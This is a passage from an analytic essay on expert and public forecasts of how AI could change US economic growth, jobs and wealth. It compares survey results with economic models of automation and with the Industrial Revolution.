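Forecasts differ more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a less than 7 percent chance, and another quarter gave it a chance of 20 percent or more.

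### The dispute over the scenario question

Respondents imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and estimated how likely each scenario was to be the panel's most common choice. Their answers are therefore metapredictions, not strictly probabilities that AI progress will be slow, moderate or rapid. A similar question had already caused trouble for LEAP.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario. It first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability of that scenario. Bouchard compared this to misreading an election forecast. A candidate predicted to win 55 percent of the vote might have a 70 or 90 percent chance of winning the election, but not a 55 percent chance. A co-author of the LEAP report at first defended the presentation, arguing that researchers can score and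 reward forecasts against a panel's later verdict. In early December 2025 the institute changed the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid".

An invented forecaster shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 80 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 15 percent to choose it anyway, because people disagree about what AI can do. Her best estimate of the vote share is

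0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 15 = 21.5 percent,

more than twice her probability. In the 2026 study, the same beliefs would lead her to answer 10 percent, since she expects "rapid" to come first only if progress really is rapid. The later question is therefore much closer to an ordinary probability. It would differ only for someone who expects the panel as a whole to get it wrong.

The 14 percent figure is still uncertain. Just before answering, respondents read that LEAP's experts had expected 22.3 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". The text correctly described this as a share of panelists, but some respondents may have read it as a probability or used it as a starting point for their own answers. LEAP also sent its own panel a shorter version of the 2026 survey in February, and its median expert gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the 2026 study. The gap could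 be due to the different mix of experts or to the later date, since AI was improving quickly.

The problem doesn't affect the forecasts of growth and employment *within* each scenario, because respondents had to assume that the scenario came true, however likely they thought it was.

Bouchard first objected to the scenarios, which the 2026 study also uses. Bouchard argued that even the slow scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence, and that none describes AI that barely improves. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, whom Bouchard considers optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. People also tend to treat the middle of a range as normal, so a range that starts high could raise everyone's expectations.

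The LEAP author replied that a panel would also choose "slow" as the best match for any slower world, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard's complaint is somewhat weaker for coding and research than it was in November 2025, because AI has advanced so much since then. But it is still a good reason not to put much weight on the finding that economists see a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress, since that figure depends on where the scenario writers set the boundary between slow and moderate. To find out how much the range of scenarios influenced the answers, researchers would have to give some respondents a version in which the slowest scenario is slower.

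### Growth with and without rapid progress

These are the median forecasts of real GDP growth, in percent a year:

| | 2025–29, no assumption | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, no assumption | 2045–49, rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
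| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

The forecast of 2.5 percent growth is close to the US average of 2.4 percent a year over the five years to 2025, but higher than most other forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine government and private forecasts for 2025 to 2029, and eight of them were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The two official forecasts that extend to the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent for that period, about one point lower than the surveyed economists expect without assuming a particular AI scenario. The economists don't attribute all of the difference to AI, but it is hard to think of another reason for so much optimism about an aging country.

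The economists' forecasts for the late 2040s fit together well. They expect 2.0 percent growth after slow progress, 2.8 after moderate and 3.5 after rapid, and weighting these by their probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6 percent,

close to the 2.5 they gave directly. If the chance of rapid progress were 28 percent instead of 14, at the expense of slow progress, the result would be 2.8. The dispute about the scenario question therefore hardly affects the economists' overall growth forecast. They expect so little extra growth from rapid progress that its probability makes little difference.

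A single percentage point does add up over time. An economy that grows by 3.5 percent a year for 25 years, instead of 2.5, ends up larger by a factor of

1.035²⁵ ÷ 1.025²⁵ = 2.36 ÷ 1.85 ≈ 1.27,

or 27 percent. Karger and colleagues get 25 percent because their rapid path starts at 3.3 percent and speeds up gradually. They put real GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion after rapid progress and $43.7 trillion otherwise. The difference is about as large, in proportion, as all US growth between 2016 and today. On the AI experts' figures for rapid progress, the economy would roughly triple in those 25 years.

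Economists and AI experts agree much more about total factor productivity than about GDP growth. Productivity has recently grown by about 1 percent a year. For the late 2040s, the economists expect 1.5 percent without assuming a particular AI scenario and 2.5 percent if AI progresses rapidly. The AI experts also expect 2.5 percent under rapid progress, although they forecast nearly two percentage points more GDP growth than the economists do. In growth accounting, that difference has to come from more labor or more capital. Since the AI experts expect a smaller share of adults to be working, they presumably expect a huge expansion of data centers and robots. Alternatively, their median forecasts for GDP and productivity may be inconsistent, because the two medians can come from different people.

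### How many people would still work

Labor force participation in the United States was 62.6 percent in January 2025. The median economist expects it to fall to 58.3 percent by 2050 without assuming a particular AI scenario, and to 55 percent if AI progresses rapidly. Under rapid progress, AI experts forecast 54 percent, superforecasters 54.6 percent and the public 57.7 percent. The annual rate was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

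Karger and colleagues translate the economists' figure into about 10 million lost jobs in three steps:

1. From 62 percent in February 2026, participation falls by 7 points to 55 percent after rapid progress. After slow progress it falls by only 2.8 points, to 59.2 percent.
2. They treat the slow scenario as a world with hardly any job losses from AI. The remaining 4.2 points, or 60 percent of the fall, are then AI's effect.
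3. The United States has about 270 million people in the relevant population, and 0.042 × 270 million ≈ 11 million. They round this down to 10 million because the method is so rough.

The estimate of job losses depends heavily on the baseline. CBO expects participation of about 62.1 percent in the late 2040s, far above the economists' figure for slow progress. Measured from CBO's baseline, the gap is 7.1 points, or about 19 million people. If Bouchard is right that the slow scenario already contains a lot of AI, that scenario may also include some of the job losses that Karger and colleagues want to measure, in which case 10 million would be too low.

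The survey weights widen the gap between the economists' forecast with no assumptions and their forecast for rapid progress from 2 percentage points, or about 5 million people, to 3.3 points, or about 9 million.

"Lost jobs" is also a loose description, because people can leave the labor force by retiring early or going back to school. The economists expect that a basic income of $1,000 a month would lower participation by 2 percentage points by 2030, whether or not AI progress was rapid. So part of any future fall in participation could come from people choosing not to work because they can afford not to. The 10 million excludes workers who lose their jobs but keep looking for work. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect unemployment of 6 percent in 2050, only one point higher than their forecast with no assumptions about AI progress, and the AI experts expect 8 percent.

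The economists' forecasts of employment by industry are harder to reconcile with the rapid scenario, in which AI does better than any human paralegal, bookkeeper or customer service agent. The economists expect information, finance and business services to employ about 20 percent of the labor force in 2050, the same as now, while the superforecasters expect that share to fall to 16 percent and the AI experts expect 18 percent. The economists expect manufacturing, construction and mining to fall from 13 to 8 percent of the labor force, and shops, transport, schools, hospitals and other services to grow from 46 to 57 percent.

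One reason may be that the economists expect firms to adopt AI slowly. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they think generative AI will assist only 24 percent of work hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. They expect 62 percent by 2050.

### Who would get the gains

The richest tenth of American households owned 71 percent of the country's wealth in 2023. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects them to own 75 percent in 2030 and 80 percent in 2050, a level that Karger and colleagues say the country last reached in 1939. The AI experts and the public also expect 80 percent in 2050, while the superforecasters expect about 75 percent whether or not progress is rapid.

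The economists also expect that workers' share of output would fall from 55 to 45 percent if AI progressed rapidly, and the AI experts expect it would fall to 40 percent. These declines are about half and three-quarters as large as the shift in Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which profits' share rose by about 20 percentage points at workers' expense.

The forecasts of household income are the least revolutionary. A typical household earned $80,610 in 2023. Adjusted for inflation, the economists expect $93,175 in 2050 with no assumptions about AI progress and $100,000 if progress is rapid. In their rapid-progress forecast, the economy would be 2.3 times as large as in 2025, but the typical household would be only 24 percent better off than in 2023. This would be a longer and more extreme version of Engels' pause in British wages. Also assuming rapid progress, the AI experts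 expect faster growth than the economists but a lower household income, $95,000. However, these medians come from separate questions, and probably few respondents checked that their answers about growth and household income were consistent.

### What the medians hide

The economists are very unsure what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. The median economist sees a one in ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be 1 percent or less, which is lower than today, and a one in ten chance that it would be 7 percent or more. The equivalent range for labor force participation in 2050 is 45.5 to 61 percent. When Karger and colleagues combine all the economists' forecasts into one distribution, they find about a 14 percent chance that participation falls below 45 percent, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

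No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth of 30 percent a year, but some individuals expect much faster growth than their group's median. A quarter of the AI experts forecast annual growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

Forecasters who expect large changes in growth also tend to expect large changes in work. Just under a quarter of the economists expect growth of at least 5 percent by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. Their median forecast of labor force participation in 2050 is 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent for the other economists. Among superforecasters, the corresponding medians are 30 and 59 percent. These high-growth groups include only 15 economists and 10 superforecasters, so the exact figures aren't reliable. But the superforecasters are clearly divided. Most expect work to carry on much as before, while a minority expect most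 adults to stop working, so their overall median of about 55 percent doesn't reflect a moderate consensus.

### Later and bolder forecasts

Experts in the LEAP survey answered separate questions about richer and poorer economies between June 16 and July 7, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports that the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, up from about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. The median expert also sees a one in ten chance that they will grow by at least 10 percent.

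This is well above the 3.5 percent forecast by the economists in the earlier study, mainly because LEAP's panel has a different mix of experts. When LEAP's members forecast US growth in February 2026, the median under rapid AI progress was 4 percent among economists, 5.5 percent among computer scientists and 6 percent among industry and policy experts. LEAP's superforecasters forecast 3.4 percent. A reported "expert" forecast can therefore change by a percentage point or more depending on how many of the experts are economists.

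The LEAP experts expect emerging and developing economies to grow by nearly 6 percent in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, with a one in ten chance of at least 11 percent. These economies grew by 4.4 percent in 2025, so their growth would rise much less than that of rich countries. They would grow 1 percentage point faster than rich countries, down from about 2.4, and since their populations are growing faster, their average incomes might barely catch up. The White House economists' fear that countries would diverge would then be partly justified, because poorer countries would catch up more slowly, though they would not become poorer.

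A 2025 survey by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined a much more extreme possibility, that AI speeds up AI research itself. The participants were eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. The survey measured AI progress by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, using twice the computing power with algorithms that need only half as much increases effective compute fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times as fast.

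The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-driven economic transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Their forecasts were much closer, at 20.5 and 18 percent, when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

But the experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would happen to the world. METR also asked them about extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap did not close when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast. The survey had 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so these medians could easily change in a larger survey.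 The events are also far more extreme than an industrial-scale transformation of growth, income or work. An economy could grow by 10 percent a year for decades without its energy use doubling in any single year.

### How the forecasts compare with history

The US economy grew by 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, faster than the 3.5 percent the economists expect in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. But the population was growing by about 1.4 percent a year in the earlier period, so growth per person was only about 2.6 percent. If the population grows by 0.3 percent a year in the late 2040s, the economists' forecast implies growth of 3.2 percent per person, faster than during the postwar boom.

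The *growth ratio* is much harder to match. Relative to growth of 1.5 percent per person without transformative AI, and with the same assumption about population, the forecasts for rapid progress come to:

| | GDP growth | Growth per person | Ratio to 1.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.1 |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 3.7% | 2.5 |
| LEAP experts, advanced economies | 5.0% | 4.7% | 3.1 |
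| AI experts | 5.3% | 5.0% | 3.3 |
| Britain's acceleration, from 1707–1822 | | 5.7% | 3.8 |
| Britain's acceleration, from the 1270–1770 average | | 7.7% | 5.2 |

All four median forecasts fall short of the lowest Industrial Revolution benchmark, though the AI experts come close. The LEAP experts give a one in ten chance of 10 percent growth, which would exceed both benchmarks based on the eighteenth century. The economists give a one in ten chance of 7 percent, which would exceed only the lower one. No group's median or 90th percentile is near the 51 percent a year that the medieval baseline would require. The comparison can instead use the difference between growth rates. Britain's growth rate rose by only 0.76 percentage points, and the economists forecast nearly as large an increase with no assumptions about AI.

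The growth forecasts suggest that many LEAP panelists who chose level 9 on the Technological Richter Scale were thinking of something other than GDP. In spring 2026, the panel gave AI a 35 percent chance of matching or exceeding the Industrial Revolution by 2040. But in the February survey, the median LEAP expert gave only a 10 percent chance that US growth in the late 2040s would be 6 percent or more, which is about what the easiest growth ratio requires. The gap is wide enough to support this interpretation even though the comparison is imperfect. The 35 percent is an average, which a few very confident people can raise, and growth could surge before 2045 and then fade.

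Rapid progress comes much closer to matching the Industrial Revolution on *the rise in income*. In this scenario, the economists expect output per hour to grow by 3.2 percent a year at first and 4 percent by the late 2040s. If growth speeds up steadily in between, output per hour would reach 2.4 times today's level in 2050 and 2.8 times in about 2054. Britain took 120 years, from 1780 to 1900, to achieve the same 2.8-fold rise. The forecast rise would take less than thirty years, which still misses a twenty-year deadline. The economists expect what a typical household can buy to rise by only 24 percent by 2050, so the forecast falls far short on that measure.

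The change in work would be smaller than Britain's during the Industrial Revolution, but faster. The share of the American labor force in services other than white-collar ones would rise by 11 percentage points in 25 years, while agriculture's share in Britain fell by 27 points in a century. At its forecast pace, the American shift would match the British one in about sixty years. However, the economists expect more than half of the 11-point rise even without assuming anything about AI, since workers have been moving into services for decades. The forecast fall in labor force participation is more unusual, because most people who left British farms found other work.

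## Economic models that lead from automation to growth

A forecaster who expects AI to take over half of all paid work still needs an economic model to convert that into a growth rate, and the available models produce very different estimates. Karger and colleagues sort them by how broadly AI replaces human labor. At the low end, AI makes a small share of tasks cheaper and adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth. At the high end, AI does all the work, including research, and growth keeps accelerating until it reaches some physical limit.

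### Adding up the savings task by task

The simplest model adds up cost savings. If AI affects tasks that make up 10 percent of the economy and makes them 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output at 2 percent lower cost:

productivity gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, Daron Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, a growth accounting result that holds for small changes. He found that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. His figures for output, 0.9 to 1.6 percent, are larger because they include the extra equipment firms would buy.

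Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula, changed the inputs, and got an answer nearly ten times as large. They split the calculation into four factors:

| | Acemoglu's inputs | Aghion and Bunel's inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labor cost saved on them | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
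| Labor's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years (the product) | 0.70% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | |

Estimates of the first factor differ most. Acemoglu's 19.9 percent comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who had people and the language model GPT-4 judge, for each task in a US government database of occupations, whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. If so, the task counts as exposed, whether AI would replace the worker or only help. Gmyrek and colleagues (2023) also scored tasks, and got 18.5 percent for rich countries. The 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who scored the abilities that jobs require. Nearly every job requires some reading and reasoning, so this method tends to count more of the economy as exposed. All three scores are based on opinions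 about the AI of 2023, and would miss tasks that only newer systems can do.

The second factor comes from a study of computer vision, though most of the exposed tasks involve language. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do for US firms. Acemoglu holds that share constant for a decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent. If costs halved every year, the share would reach 80 percent. The third factor is an average of results from a few experiments on workers who use AI. Acemoglu left out a study of programmers because its task was too narrow, but Aghion and Bunel include it.

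Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year with the lowest plausible value for every factor and 1.24 with the highest. Karger and colleagues report the paper's result as 0.5 to 1.3 points, which matches neither this range nor the paper's other estimate, 0.8 to 1.3. Aghion and Bunel get that other estimate by assuming that AI will repeat the productivity surge that came with information technology in the United States or with electricity in Europe, rather than by using the formula.

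More recent estimates are mostly closer to Aghion and Bunel's than to Acemoglu's. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) applies the method to 65 US industries and estimates gains of up to 0.9 points a year. An earlier version of the work, summarized in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, estimates that output per hour will gain 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries like the United States, depending on the speed of adoption. The range is 0.2 to 0.8 in countries like Italy and Japan, which have less of the office work that AI does best. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from data on how people use its Claude models. But the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which Karger and colleagues also cite, projects that AI will make GDP only 1.5 percent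 larger by 2035.

None of these gains would repeat Britain's acceleration. Adding even 1.8 points to ordinary per-person growth of 1.5 percent would raise it to 3.3 percent, but matching the lowest British growth ratio would take 5.7 percent.

The boost to growth is also temporary. Suppose AI cuts costs by 6.8 percent over ten years and firms then have no more tasks to automate. Annual growth is about 0.7 percentage points higher for that decade and then returns to its old rate, though the economy stays almost 7 percent larger. Keeping growth higher in the next decade would require AI to produce the same savings again in other tasks. Aghion and Bunel's two historical surges both faded. Labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, then fell to 1.4 percent. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent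 with the spread of the internet, then fell to 1 percent after 2007. Economic slumps may partly explain both declines.

An online reply, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel partly agree. They consider their own estimate a lower bound in one respect, because it ignores AI's help in producing new ideas, which could raise growth permanently.

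If AI were good enough to bring the first three factors to 100 percent, the formula would give a 57 percent rise in productivity over ten years and growth per person of a little over 6 percent. But the formula is unreliable for changes this big because it doesn't account for how the tasks depend on one another.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

Many economists think that automating some of the tasks in production can raise output only up to a limit set by the remaining tasks. For example, a hospital with perfect diagnoses still needs someone to perform the operation. Similarly, if a trip takes an hour by train and an hour on foot, an instantaneous train would cut it to one hour, and no further improvement in trains could shorten it.

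The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. If σ is 0.5 and a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, its use rises by only about 5 percent relative to theirs. Tasks with σ below 1 are complements. Total output Y then depends on the output of each task, Yᵢ, as follows:

Y = ( ∫ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and output is 1 divided by the average of 1/Yᵢ. This is also how to find the average speed of the trip.

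Suppose that 100 workers spread themselves evenly over all tasks and that each task's output is 1. Then AI makes half of the tasks free, so that their output is practically infinite and 1/Yᵢ is zero:

- Before AI, output is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.
- If the workers stay where they are, output is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.
- If the 50 freed workers move to the other tasks, the output of those tasks doubles, and total output is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × ½) = 4.

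So output doubles or quadruples depending on what 50 people do next. If *f* is the share of tasks that AI can't do, the general formulas are

gain if workers stay = (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

gain if workers move = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Two much-cited papers with opposite reputations use almost the same mathematics here. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the formula for workers who stay when they show how little extreme automation might achieve. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the one for workers who move when they show how much it might. They also prefer different values of σ. The table shows how many times larger output becomes:

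| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3, stay | σ = 0.3, move | σ = 0.5, stay | σ = 0.5, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software in US GDP) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third (roughly, all office work) | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row to argue that an infinite supply of office work would make the country only 18 percent richer (19 percent without their rounding). The calculation is right if nothing else changes, including that the people who used to do a third of the economy's work add nothing elsewhere. That might be realistic for the first few years, but over decades it is too pessimistic unless most of them retire or can't do the remaining jobs.

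The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is hard to estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu cite US estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure substitution between capital and labor. Firms respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks, so capital and labor look easier to substitute than tasks are. This is a reason to choose a lower value, such as Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, though it doesn't show that 0.3 is right.

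Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, automation makes some goods so cheap that people spend most of their money on whatever is still expensive. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, an economy can automate more and more work while growing at a steady rate. They also found that growth could explode if AI automated all production and research.

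### Weak links in the American economy

Charles Jones has developed the bottleneck argument furthest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Computing power has grown about 100 million times since the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at around 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. Electricity, engines and antibiotics didn't change that rate either. Each of these inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and AI may do the same.

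Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated how much automation has contributed to past growth. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people do. In US private business since 1950, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

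These results depend on data about which tasks firms automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's research tool. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then run the model forward, with automation also speeding up research. If machines keep improving at the pace they have in private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. That rate is higher than needed to match Britain's acceleration on either eighteenth-century baseline. The two runs use the same model, bottlenecks and σ, and differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

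The authors call their estimates preliminary, and the estimates have changed during 2026. In the slow case, the February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put output in 2060 at 19 percent above what it would have been at constant growth. The March draft lowered that to 13 percent. In the fast case, growth rose from just under 10 percent in the March draft to 13 percent in slides that Jones presented in May.

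Long-run growth depends on whether people always keep some of the work. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. If AI can do everything, growth explodes. But in the slow case, growth looks the same in both futures for the next 75 years, so even in 2100 economists couldn't tell from growth figures which one was coming.

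In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent growth by 2040 because he expects automation sooner than Jones is willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes more specific criticisms of the model. New ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice companies would direct research at their bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't specifically speed up its own development. And it has no digital workers whose numbers could grow through investment. These are good criticisms, but the post acknowledges that extensions to the model are much easier to propose than to build.

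Bottlenecks can also protect jobs. Jones mentions that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Automating three quarters of a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable, but automating all of it, as self-driving cars might for Uber drivers, pushes wages down.

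### Growth that pays for more growth

An economy can use its output to build more machines, but not to add more people. If AI can do people's work, however, a company that wants more workers can buy more computers instead.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy argued in 2021 that automation would restore a feedback loop that accelerated growth for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke around 1900, when families in richer countries began having fewer children. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, provided that someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

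Erdil and Besiroglu describe the loop with two equations. The first is for output:

Y = A × K^β

A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can produce, which now includes AI workers. The second is for technology, which improves faster with more research effort I but more slowly as the easy ideas run out:

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. US data suggest that λ/φ is about 0.32, so doubling research effort makes technology about 25 percent better than it would otherwise have been (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25). Suppose β is 1 and the economy doubles everything it invests in, including research. Twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, and better technology raises that by a quarter, so output is 2.5 times as large. The economy then has more than twice as much to invest in the next round.

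Without AI workers, β is about a third, because most production also needs people. Doubling investment then makes output about 1.6 times as large, and each round of the loop is weaker than the last. Replacing labor with AI makes the loop accelerate instead. The loop accelerates once β exceeds 0.68, so acceleration doesn't require perfect returns to scale.

Growth will accelerate if the condition holds, but the condition doesn't determine how soon. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate rises by 25 percent each time output doubles. An economy growing at 3 percent a year would take about 94 years to reach 30 percent growth, compared with about 21 years if it started at 10 percent.

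The starting speed depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even with no technological progress, growth passes 30 percent a year if

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. Their estimate of the cost is $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a guess that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a savings rate of 20 percent, which is normal for a rich country, this is just cheap enough. If the brain's equivalent is ten times as high, the economy would have to save everything it produces. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would make up that factor of ten in a little over eight years. But the estimate leaves out the cost of robots, and it assumes that buying hundreds of millions of AI workers wouldn't drive up the price of chips. In 2023, all the computing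 hardware in the world could have run at most 100 million of them.

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed many models of this kind and found outcomes that range from slightly faster growth to infinite output in finite time. No real economy can produce infinite output, so a model that predicts it has left something out. The useful result is that growth accelerates in many different models once AI replaces labor in both production and research.

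Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, combined these pieces in a simulator called *GATE* (2025). Spending on computing makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more computing and research. The model also includes costs for expanding investment too quickly, which slow this loop. Users can change the assumptions on a website, so the credibility of any growth path GATE produces depends on the assumptions they choose.

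Fast growth in these models doesn't guarantee that most people get richer. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". Karger and colleagues present these as the odds of explosive growth *if* AI can broadly replace labor, which is a weaker claim. For example, if the chance of such AI by 2100 is 80 percent, even odds of both the AI and explosive growth imply a 62.5 percent chance of explosive growth once the AI exists.

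### What could hold growth back

Governments might not allow AI-driven growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the economic and military rewards would be so great that controls on AI would work about as well as controls on nuclear weapons, which slowed their spread but didn't stop it. They add that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out. This is a good reply to the idea of a worldwide ban on powerful AI, but it is less convincing about the rules Marc Andreessen complained of, such as those on who may practice medicine, because a country can keep those rules without other countries' cooperation.

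Such rules act as bottlenecks, as does AI that is too unreliable to work unsupervised. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth might not happen if people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks and σ was about a third. Output could then grow eightfold if workers moved to the remaining tasks, but growth would reach 30 percent a year only if this happened within eight years. The same rise over twenty years would still be growth of 11 percent a year, so an obstacle can prevent explosive growth and still allow a transformation well beyond Britain's in the Industrial Revolution.

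Energy and land are also limited. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, stresses that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that built-up areas cover only 1.5 percent of habitable land. On those figures, the economy could grow roughly a hundredfold before running out of either.

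This shows how far growth could go, but a shortage of power plants could slow it long before it reached that limit. China's record is better evidence of how fast an economy can grow. Its economy grew by around 10 percent a year for long periods and 15 percent in its best years. Explosive growth would have to be twice as fast as those best years, while an acceleration on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would require less than China's usual pace. However, China had the advantage of copying existing technology.

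Research may depend on slow physical experiments. Aghion and Bunel give the example of GNoME, an AI system that proposed huge numbers of new materials, each of which still needs testing in a laboratory. More robots could run more tests at once, but a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, even if smarter researchers design it. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that growth could explode without faster research because the number of AI workers grows so quickly. They concede that explosive growth would be much harder to achieve this way, since making more of the same goods isn't the same as making better ones.

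A related objection is that physical work in general will be hard to automate. Erdil and Besiroglu find this one of the more compelling objections but doubt that the gap between AI's first visible effect on the economy and full automation could last more than 30 or 40 years. They add that if tasks are complements, automating the last ones brings the largest gains, so growth could be slow for decades and then very fast.

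Some people will always want a human to do certain things. Jones suggests art, music and sports, and Jones and Tonetti mention teaching kindergarten and comforting a patient with dementia. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that many who raise this objection aren't taking seriously the idea of an AI that can do whatever a person can. Their reply may work for accounting, but not for football, because fans want to watch people play. The effect on growth depends largely on how many tasks people want humans to do. If they insisted on human workers for a tenth of all tasks, output could still rise 27-fold to 100-fold. If they did so for half, it would rise about threefold or fourfold.

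Growth might also go unrecorded in GDP, since official statistics are bad at counting free services. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. They think statisticians would be unlikely to miss a tenfold acceleration. Statisticians could more easily miss part of a rise from 2 to 3 percent.

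### How much work AI would have to take over

The bottleneck formulas can also run backward, from a growth rate to the automation it requires. For growth per person to average 5.7 percent over twenty years instead of 1.5, AI would have to multiply output by

(1.057 ÷ 1.015)²⁰ ≈ 2.25
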